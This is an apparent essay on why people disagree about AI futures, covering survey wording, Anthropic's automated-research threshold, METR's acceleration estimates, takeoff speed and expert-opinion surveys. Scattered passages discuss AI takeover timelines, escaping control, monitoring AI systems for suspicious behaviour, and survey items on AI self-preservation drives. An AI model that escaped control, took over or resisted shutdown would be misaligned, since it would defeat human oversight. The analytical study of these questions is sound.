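The claim in the second step has to settle the original dispute, meaning that the two people would agree about the original question if they both accepted the claim or both rejected it. This is nearly the same as a double crux, which is why Sabien's method also begins with definitions. Chalmers adds that the claim must not settle the dispute merely by settling what the word means. For example, a ruling from the president of an astronomical society could end an argument about whether Pluto is a planet, but nobody would learn anything about Pluto.

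Many disputes are partly verbal. Ana and Ben might define AGI differently and also disagree by three years about when AI will outdo scientists. The same question can cause a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a substantive one between another, so nobody can mark it as verbal in advance. A shared word can also hide a disagreement. If Ana and Ben both answer "2033" but mean different things by AGI, their answers will match even though they expect different futures.

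The test can fail when people have no other words for their disagreement. Chalmers gives the example of a language whose only moral term is "good". Its speakers could have a real moral disagreement but couldn't express it without that term. "Catastrophe" can lead to a similar problem. Two people may agree on every fact about the permanent dictatorship, while one considers it nearly as bad as extinction and the other considers it much less bad. They can drop "catastrophe" and still argue about how bad the outcome is. If they also drop "bad", "worse" and every similar word, they will still disagree but won't be able to express it.

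### How much wording changes forecasts

People can also give different answers to questions that seem to mean the same thing. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers about full automation. It asked some of them, chosen at random, when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others the same question about every occupation. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

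An occupation seems to be a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The 69-year gap, which also surprised the surveyors, suggests that many researchers hadn't worked out what their answer to one question implied about the other. A member of the team behind the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel later said that people can reasonably dispute whether tasks and occupations are equivalent. For instance, someone might think that a judge's job includes being accountable to the public, which no list of tasks would cover. But such differences would explain the gap only if the researchers had them in mind.

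The answer format also affects risk estimates. In another 2023 survey, the institute asked about the chance of human extinction by 2100. When people answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. The same team member saw this as a problem with measuring very small probabilities, separate from the effects of phrasing. Someone who compares risk estimates from two questionnaires needs to know which answer format each one used.

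In November 2025, critics objected to how the institute had reported a question from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The question described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by the end of 2030. Even in the slow scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person around eight hours, and robots could make coffee and load the dishwasher in some modern homes. One critic thought that this was nearly AGI, and complained that respondents couldn't choose anything slower. One of the report's authors replied that respondents were choosing the scenario that matched best, so "slow" also covered slower futures, but agreed that the published results should have mentioned this. The author added that some people thought AI had already achieved the slow scenario.

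The other, more serious problem was that the institute reported a share of votes as a probability. The question asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, and the institute reported it as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The two can be very different. For example, a forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote might be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

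Two panel members could both answer 23% and expect very different things. One might see a 23% chance that progress is so fast that the whole panel votes for "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody does, which averages to 23%. The other might be certain that 2030 will be a borderline case in which 23% of the panel votes for "rapid". The institute's original wording was right for the first person but not for the second, who gave no chance to unmistakably rapid progress. By December 2, 2025, the institute had corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

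### Capability thresholds

People can drop a word when nothing practical depends on its meaning. Chalmers points out that they can't do this in a murder trial or a contract dispute, where the meaning of a word has practical consequences. The same is true of capability thresholds, the stated levels of AI ability at which a company or government expects risks or duties to change.

Anthropic's policy sets several capability thresholds. One covers AI that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. A higher one covers AI that could replace a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop new weapons of this kind. Both describe what a model can do, but the threshold for automated AI research can also depend on how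 fast models are improving, and Anthropic itself decides whether that threshold has been met.

There are two ways to meet this threshold. One is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than about five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which has several conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate. The new rate must be double the one it would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
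- It must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
- Continuing the trend must seem likely to accelerate progress even more.

Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In the policy's example, developers normally triple their computing power each year and also become three times as efficient at using it, for a ninefold gain. At twice that rate, the gain in a year would be 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold. Doubling the researchers' productivity might not be enough, because twice the input doesn't always produce twice the progress.

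The threshold also depends on the choice of baseline. An earlier version of the policy used the average from early 2018 to early 2024, which Anthropic estimated at roughly 35-fold a year, so the threshold required a gain of about 1,000-fold in one year. That version also allowed Anthropic to count projected progress.

In autumn 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its filings with the US financial regulator show how its assessment changed. In the amendment of November 2, it warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the definition, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Eight days later, in a second amendment, it said it had met the definition. Zinner (2026) compared the versions in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and on "what we expect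 from future models", rather than on what it had observed from current ones. It also removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

A day before that second amendment, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. If we apply Chalmers's test and drop the phrase "met the threshold", one document describes what a single model can do and the other describes how fast the company expects its models to improve, so they can both be right.

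The test doesn't settle every disagreement about the threshold. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's August risk report with access to unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The public version of the report gave the acceleration as less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR calculated that the figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97.

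If the threshold is exactly 2, a difference of 0.03 determines whether it has been crossed, but nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own estimate of the speed-up by October was also about twofold, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold. In November, METR's Ajeya Cotra read the newer assessment alongside the policy and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it by then.

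Expected progress is worth counting because by the time an acceleration shows up on a benchmark, the research behind it is already finished, and any safety measures meant to govern that research will be late. In its November 2 filing, Anthropic admitted that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

However, outsiders can't easily check an expectation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The redacted material included forecasts of future models' performance. The November 10 filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when.

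The consequences of meeting the threshold have also changed. Earlier versions of the policy required particular safety and security measures at each capability level, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. At this threshold, its own plans include keeping logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. It also plans to do ambitious security research and to report on its progress, with outside review.

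A crux questionnaire might ask whether any AI company will meet its threshold for AI-accelerated research by the end of 2026. The answer is yes under Anthropic's wording. If the question counted only acceleration the company had already observed, METR and Anthropic could still disagree. Someone who said in advance that a "yes" would shorten their timeline therefore has to decide which version of the question they meant.

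## Takeoff speed

Few answers on a crux questionnaire affect as many others as the one about takeoff speed. Suppose someone expects takeoff to last twenty years, then learns that it will last six months. They would probably revise their views on how much warning people will get, which safety research is worth doing now and whether governments can react in time. Most disagreement about speed concerns one proposed mechanism, in which AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research faster.

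### Measures of speed

The most direct measure of takeoff speed is the calendar time between two levels of capability. In the scenario *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within a single year. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the same takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029.

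The other common measure is how long the world economy takes to double its output. At 3% growth a year this takes about 23 years, and at 30% it takes less than three. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

A takeoff can be fast in calendar time but slow in economic output. Suppose an AI company goes from automated coding to superintelligence within ten months in 2030. Its systems design promising drugs and a much better battery, but clinical trials still take years, factories need permits and most firms are slow to change how they work. By 2035, world economic growth has risen from 3% to 5% a year, so output doubles every 14 years.

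In another possible future, companies put a roughly human-level system into millions of robots and offices, and world output doubles in a year with no slower doubling first. But nobody builds anything far more capable than a person for another 15 years. That takeoff is fast if measured by output and slow if measured by calendar time. If one person calls either future "fast" and another calls it "slow", they may disagree only about what the words mean.

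### How research could speed itself up

If a company's AI can do the work of its researchers, it can speed up its own improvement. When it finds a better algorithm, the same chips can run more copies of it, or a more capable version, which speeds up the search for the next one. But researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each new one takes more work. Progress accelerates only if the AI's research ability grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems.

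This balance can be expressed as r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is how much an AI system can do with a given amount of computing power, and cumulative research effort is all the work that has gone into improving that efficiency so far. If r is greater than 1, progress accelerates by itself.

Suppose r is 2, and cumulative research effort doubles in the first 12 months after AI takes over the research. Software efficiency doubles twice, so research goes four times as fast. The next doubling requires twice as much work as the last one, but at four times the speed it takes six months. If r is 1, twice the work at twice the speed takes another 12 months. If r is 0.5, efficiency rises only 1.4-fold, and the second doubling takes 17 months.

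| Value of r | First doubling of effort | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |

The table assumes that r stays constant and that the company adds no chips or human researchers. Companies do add both, so AI can keep improving quickly even if r is below 1. And r can't stay at 2 forever, because the last row would then have infinitely many doublings within 24 months. The disagreement is about how much AI will improve before r falls below 1.

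Scarce computing power could break the loop earlier. An AI might think of a thousand ideas in a day, but it needs chips to find out which of them work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × experiment computing power^0.45

With the same chips, ten times the labour makes progress only about 3.5 times as fast. If better software adds labour but no chips, the condition for acceleration in the example above becomes 0.55 × r > 1, so r must exceed about 1.8. A loop with an r of 1.5 would speed up if computing power for experiments grew along with the AI workforce, and otherwise slow down.

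This formula lets extra labour make up for some of the missing chips, which a strict bottleneck would not allow. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, considered what happens when AI speeds up coding but nothing else. If coding was half of the work and the other half can't go any faster, output can at most double, even if coding becomes instant. If an experiment takes a month to run, an AI that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person still has to wait a month for the result. But it may be able to learn the same thing from a smaller experiment, so a bottleneck that looks strict may not be.

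### The authors of *AI 2027* and their critics

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) predicted that superhuman AI would have a greater impact over the following decade than the Industrial Revolution did. Their scenario has two endings, one in which developers race ahead and one in which they slow down. When it was published in April 2025, they considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, although their median dates were somewhat later. They expect progress to be continuous but to accelerate sharply around the time that AI automates AI research.

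Twelve days later, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out an alternative in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so the word doesn't mean minor. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because new methods have an effect only after companies build products with them and people change how they work. There is a limit to how fast each of these stages can go. Even if a laboratory invents a better model in a week, a hospital needs just as long to test it and retrain its staff. They reject fast takeoff, and expect people to stay in control of AI and to spend more and more of their working time controlling it.

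They also doubt that automated research would lead to superintelligence, because a better technical design can't overcome the external obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems. But they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that "it is more likely that we're wrong if RSI [recursive self-improvement] is achieved". Recursive self-improvement, the loop in which AI automates AI research, is therefore a crux by their own account.

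In July 2025, members of both groups spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. In November they published a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, who had brought them together. In it, they used "strong AGI" for systems that can learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as the best people, and can do almost everything people do, faster and more cheaply.

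Both groups thought AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI arrived. When AI automated one part of the research process, another part would hold it up, so research would accelerate, "but not dramatically so". Both thought strong AGI probably wouldn't arrive before 2029. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, the three *AI 2027* authors who took part, gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033, two to four years later than their medians when they published the scenario. Both groups thought AI might soon match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks and yet still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029.

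Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that if developers built and deployed strong AGI within a decade, things would not be normal at all. Everyone also agreed that alignment was unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous. They therefore supported independent audits and protection for whistleblowers whichever side turned out to be right. Their remaining disagreements were mostly about what happens later:

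| Question | Authors of *AI 2027* | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| What happens when AI automates AI research? | An intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid gains in capability | Other bottlenecks, such as a lack of real-world data, limit the gains |
| Where will strong AGI come from? | From the current line of development, more likely than not within a decade | From a feedback loop with the real world, which limits the pace |
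| How much do benchmark scores reveal about real work? | Some are important evidence of how close automated research is | Much less; people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years |
| Can other safeguards make up for unsolved alignment? | For weaker systems, but probably not as AI becomes increasingly superhuman | They will help to manage the effects of AI |

The failed search at the workshop suggests that events may not settle the argument soon. The two groups expected very different things in the long run but much the same things until 2029, so most of what happened before then would fit both views. A reader of the Asterisk essay proposed a sharper test, in which AI does 60–70% of the tasks in AI research by 2027 while people still supply the creative hypotheses and choose the direction. The reader asked whether that would be enough to start the dynamics that *AI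 2027* predicts, or whether AI would have to match people at every part of research.

### Erdil and Barnett on the remaining bottlenecks

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett discussed what AI still lacked in a 2025 podcast, when both worked at the research group Epoch AI. They measured AI's impact by economic growth. Erdil's median forecast was that US growth would take 30 to 35 years to rise above 5% a year, and Barnett's was 10 to 15 years. Barnett thought 30% growth might take around 20 years, so even the more optimistic of the two expected a much slower transformation than the one in *AI 2027*.

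Barnett argued that games, language and mathematics had each seemed hard for AI until researchers found the right approach and enough computing power, and that perhaps only one or two major obstacles were left. One might be agency, the ability to pursue a goal over many steps and adjust the plan along the way. Erdil replied that developers had increased computing power about a billionfold in a decade to get that far. If they could increase it only another thousandfold by 2030, they might overcome one more obstacle, and it might not be agency. He also thought the list of obstacles would grow, since solving one problem in AI had often revealed another.

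Erdil and Barnett also disagreed about what failures on simple tasks meant. In one puzzle, a model had to find a password in one of 16 numbered files. If a file was empty, all the files with lower numbers were empty too. The password therefore had to be in the last file, since if that one were empty, every file would be. Language models of the time could solve advanced mathematics problems, but they opened the files at random. Erdil saw this as a sign that they lacked something basic, and pointed out that no benchmark showed a clear upward trend in general agency. Barnett had watched models get stuck in similar loops when they used a web browser, but he thought large-scale training by trial and error might fix this within a few years.

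Barnett asked Erdil why he kept shortening his timelines but didn't adopt Barnett's. Erdil had recently cut his forecast for AI that can do any remote job from about 40 years to about 30, because mathematical ability and AI companies' revenue had both grown faster than he expected. But he had not been similarly surprised by progress in agency, which he considered the real bottleneck. Both men thought that the routine work of millions of people might matter more to the economy than a data centre full of brilliant AI researchers. Someone with that view would learn more from evidence that AI can run an office than from evidence that it speeds up research.

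### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on the research loop comes from METR, which estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

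The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. From October 2025, scores rose 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. The result also depended on unreleased models. Mowshowitz pointed out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that scores jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and that the underlying rate did not change.

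METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues in three steps that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have helped researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra is on METR's staff but did not work on the assessment.

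1. Progress comes from both computing power and better algorithms. If growth in computing power hasn't sped up, algorithms have to supply all the acceleration. In the example from Anthropic's policy, an 81-fold gain with the usual tripling of computing power requires a 27-fold gain in efficiency, which is three triplings in a year instead of one. Cotra allows for uncertainty and assumes that algorithms improve two to three times as fast as before.
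2. Researchers need chips as well as time to find better algorithms. If the two matter equally, the effective amount of labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the amount of help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate is that it is now about tenfold.

A tenfold gain would mean each researcher does ten days of work in a day. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a gain of about twelvefold, but this is weak evidence because people are poor judges of their own productivity.

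Tadepalli thinks AI's share of the acceleration is smaller. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a reason to give them more chips for experiments, and METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out. In Greenblatt's formula, making software progress 2.5 times as fast takes 5.3 times the labour if the number of chips stays the same. If chips increase in step with labour, 2.5 times as much of each is enough, and the extra labour alone would have made progress only about 1.7 times as fast. With this adjustment, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. This matters for takeoff because a company can copy software at once but has to buy or build its chips.

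METR's assessment is good evidence on whether AI already speeds up AI research a lot, and AI probably does so at one company on well-specified tasks. The assessment is much weaker evidence on whether the acceleration will sustain itself. A new tool could double the pace of research even if r is below 1, but the pace would then fall back as ideas got harder to find. METR saw no obvious bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details.

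The pace of research doubled earlier in the process than many people expected. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". This resembles the situation in the reader's question about the joint essay. If a doubling counts as dramatic, both groups had expected a smaller effect at this stage. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had criticised the company for overlooking the possibility that research would accelerate substantially before AI fully automated it.

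Kokotajlo's group changed its forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's figures that the acceleration due to AI was about 1.7 times, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. A company reaches that milestone when it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Everyone in the group now thinks a company will probably reach it in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Mowshowitz updated only slightly, because he had already expected something like METR's result. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

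The same evidence is less informative for someone who doubts that benchmarks measure the right thing. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. They still expect capabilities to improve quickly, and they take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to plan regular tests of whether AI can do open-ended research. Agents starting to pass those tests would probably change the researchers' views more than another doubling of benchmark progress would.

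Kapoor and colleagues also treat bottlenecks as changeable. They agree that clinical trials would delay AI-designed drugs, but ask whether regulators and researchers could make testing faster, for instance by replacing some of it with computer simulation. Someone who accepts that bottlenecks can change can't just assume that today's institutions will keep output growth slow.

### How the answer affects other questions

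A faster takeoff leaves less time between the first clear warning and the point when it is too late to act. Suppose the public learns in January 2029 that AI can replace a company's entire research staff. Someone who expects the rest of takeoff to last eight months will conclude that people have until September to act, while someone who expects 15 years will expect to see several generations of stronger systems, and probably some accidents, before any system could take over.

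The amount of warning also depends on which measure of takeoff is fast. Most people notice AI through their jobs, prices and the products they use, so a takeoff that is fast in capability and slow in output would give the public few signs. The public would see even fewer if the company kept its best models to itself, which is one reason both sides of the *AI 2027* debate want governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

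Early safety work is often more valuable if takeoff is fast. Researchers then have to rely mostly on what they prepared beforehand, whereas in a slow takeoff they can test their methods on each new generation of AI, correct their mistakes, and leave some problems until the relevant systems exist. But this doesn't apply to all early work, because long projects may not finish in time. Suppose a system would take three years to arrive at the current pace. If progress becomes twice as fast, the system will arrive after 18 months, when a three-year project to prepare for it is only half finished. Faster progress therefore raises the value of work that developers can use at once and lowers the value of starting a new doctoral programme.

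AI might also speed up safety research, which would help in a fast takeoff if people could trust the AI's results and companies gave the work enough computing power. METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment before METR reached a conclusion.

Governments would have trouble keeping up with a takeoff that lasts months. The European Union took more than three years to turn its AI Act from a proposal into law. In a fast takeoff, officials would have to rely on existing powers and on information that companies had already agreed to share. A slow takeoff would give them time to respond to accidents and negotiate with other countries. But it might never seem like an emergency if the change were gradual enough, and it would also give more developers time to catch up, which would make an agreement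 harder to enforce.

These differences lead to opposite recommendations. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and has called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that drastic interventions would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. They would rather make society more resilient to the failures and attacks that alignment doesn't prevent.

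### Is speed the right question?

*The Crux List* leaves open whether a slower takeoff is safer. It might not be, because extra time helps only if people use it. Someone who thinks that no company will slow down voluntarily and that no government will intervene may give the same risk estimate for a one-year takeoff as for a ten-year one, in which case takeoff speed isn't a crux for them. The same may be true of someone who thinks that alignment is easy, though their estimate would be much lower.

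Another reason is that the total length of takeoff may matter less than how the time is divided. Safety researchers would learn most from systems that are capable enough to show the dangerous behaviour but too weak to escape control. A two-year takeoff that spent 18 months at that stage could be safer than a ten-year takeoff that passed through it in a week.

Someone filling in a questionnaire could therefore replace "Will takeoff be fast?" with several narrower questions. How many months will pass between the first AI that can replace a company's researchers and the first that people can no longer stop? Will research keep accelerating if the supply of chips doesn't? Will anyone outside the company know takeoff is happening?

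## A few central disagreements or many

Splitting "Will takeoff be fast?" into three narrower questions, and then splitting each of those, soon produces a list as long as Mowshowitz's. Other writers reduce a whole debate to two, three or five questions. A short questionnaire is enough if a few disagreements produce all the others, but if most disagreements are separate, it will often miss the question that divides a particular pair of people.

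### Long and short lists

Mowshowitz took the length of *The Crux List* as evidence that there are many disagreements, which "influence and interact with each other in complex ways". For example, he asked whether AGIs could coordinate better than people can, perhaps by reading each other's source code. If they can, they may respect property rights among themselves but cut humans out. He raised the coordination question again when he asked whether people could still control the future if they did not control most capable AGIs.

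In *Re: The Crux List*, Zoellner argued that people with hands-on experience of AI deserve extra deference because they best know the many details that the risk depends on.

Several writers have produced much shorter lists. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) is a review of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that artificial superintelligence would kill everyone. Second Thoughts' newsletter post *What Are the Real Questions in AI?* covers AI policy in general. *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* (2025), a talk by the policy researcher Helen Toner, is about how the technology itself will develop. Tawil looked for the main disputes about jobs in *The AI Labor Debate* (2026), and Shenk looked for those about economic growth in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026).

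| List | Subject | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Kraus | Human extinction | How hard is alignment? Would a misaligned AI succeed in overthrowing humanity? What will happen before the first superhuman AI? |
| Second Thoughts | AI policy | How much impact will AI have, and when? Could a catastrophe come without warning? Is international cooperation feasible? Is the world safer with one dominant power or several? Should AIs have rights? |
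| Toner | The technology | How far can the current approach go? How much can AI improve AI? Will AI remain a tool? |
| Tawil | Jobs | How fast will AI improve and employers adopt it? How many new jobs will it create, and how soon? |
| Shenk | Economic growth | Which jobs can AI automate? Will institutions hold back its use? Can it automate innovation? |

No question appears on all five lists, partly because the lists have different subjects. Even lists on overlapping subjects differ in their questions. Toner left out AGI timelines as unproductive, while Second Thoughts puts them first.

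Some of the questions combine several smaller ones. The first question in the Second Thoughts post covers how quickly and broadly AI will advance, whether it will work in the physical world, whether progress will stop near human level, and whether economic growth will explode. The post argues that most other topics reduce to its five questions. Its example is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Someone's opinion of them probably depends on how they see catastrophic risk and whether they think powerful AI is safer in many hands or in few.

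Kraus's three questions depend on one another. Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment to building a space probe, whose faults often appear only after launch. They expect safety methods that worked on weaker systems to fail on the first system that could kill everyone. Kraus doubts that the break between these systems will be so sharp. Without a sharp break, developers could use each generation of AI to help align the next, so this doubt affects his answers to the first and third questions.

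His second question seems more separate. Kraus argues that intelligence is not the same as power, and that a misaligned AI might fail if laboratories had better security or if billions of other AI agents opposed it. But Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those agents on humanity's side, which is also a question about alignment.

The length of a list is therefore a poor guide to the number of central disagreements. *List of disagreements in AI safety*, a wiki page that nests its questions much as Mowshowitz did, suggests a better criterion by defining cruxes as the smallest set of questions whose answers determine the answers to all the others. If a person's answers to a hundred questions could be predicted from their answers to three, the debate would have three central disagreements.

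### Tools and agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examined which answers experts tend to give together. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. Field used a language model to extract objections from 42 earlier interviews with AI researchers and turned the nine main ones into statements, which respondents rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

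| Statement (shortened) | Share who agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters morally | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
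| People generally overstate catastrophic risks | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

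The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from only seven people.

Some answers were correlated. People who thought that future AIs would be tools without goals also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn AI off. Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. People who expected AIs to develop drives for self-preservation were more likely to say that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field calls this the view of AI as an uncontrollable agent. Answers also varied with when, if ever, people wanted AGI to be built. Respondents who wanted it soon rated the off-switch statement 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted it built rated it 1.8.

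This partly supports a short list, and the division resembles Toner's question about whether AI will remain a tool. But the clusters are loose. Field linked two statements if their correlation was at least 0.25, a level at which one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. The diagram includes only the five statements with the strongest correlations, so the pattern looks tidier than it is in the full set of answers.

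Many respondents also held beliefs from both clusters. Since 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people overstate them, at least 20% must have agreed with both. These beliefs are compatible, since someone can put the risk at 1%, think that most public warnings exaggerate it, and still want researchers to work on it.

Field also asked how well people knew some technical terms. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. About 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to say that people overstate the risks, but the correlation was weak (R = −0.23, about 5% of the variation). The gap was larger for scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors.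 Of those who knew this term well, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. But worry about AI could also lead people to read that research, since they have more reason to learn about the dangers. Safety researchers knew slightly less than the others about machine learning, so the sceptics might be the better-informed group by Zoellner's standard of hands-on experience.

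Field included a small experiment that could help to separate these explanations. Each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings: an excerpt about alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's essay on dangerous technologies, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic account of the near future. The fourth, for comparison, was a *WIRED* article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Respondents then rated the nine statements again. Their answers moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to show that the texts had an effect.

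Field takes the small changes as a sign that people have robust worldviews, but the evidence for this is thin. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The texts also took less than five minutes to read. A week of reading might change the mind of someone who has thought of AI as ordinary software for ten years, even if five minutes would not.

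### Disagreements at the root of an argument

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied people's arguments instead of their survey answers. They used language models to analyse 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews, from April 2018 to March 2026. The models summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, then broke each argument into a conclusion and its premises. They also filled in premises that a guest had left unstated but seemed to rely on.

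The models sorted the premises into five types, then compared optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for pairs of claims that could not both be true. A disagreement is a root if it would remain after the two people settled their other disagreements, and derivative if it would disappear once they settled a root. The percentages below are for the debate about existential risk.

| Type of premise | Example | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
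|---|---|---|---|
| Causal (what leads to what) | A personal AI assistant will block other AIs' attempts at persuasion | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast (what will happen) | AI systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual (what is or was true) | Nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative (what is good or bad) | Human extinction would be unacceptable | 16.6% | 11.1% |
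| Definitional (what a term covers) | Controlling a superintelligence for ever amounts to building a "perpetual safety machine" | about 5% | about 4% |

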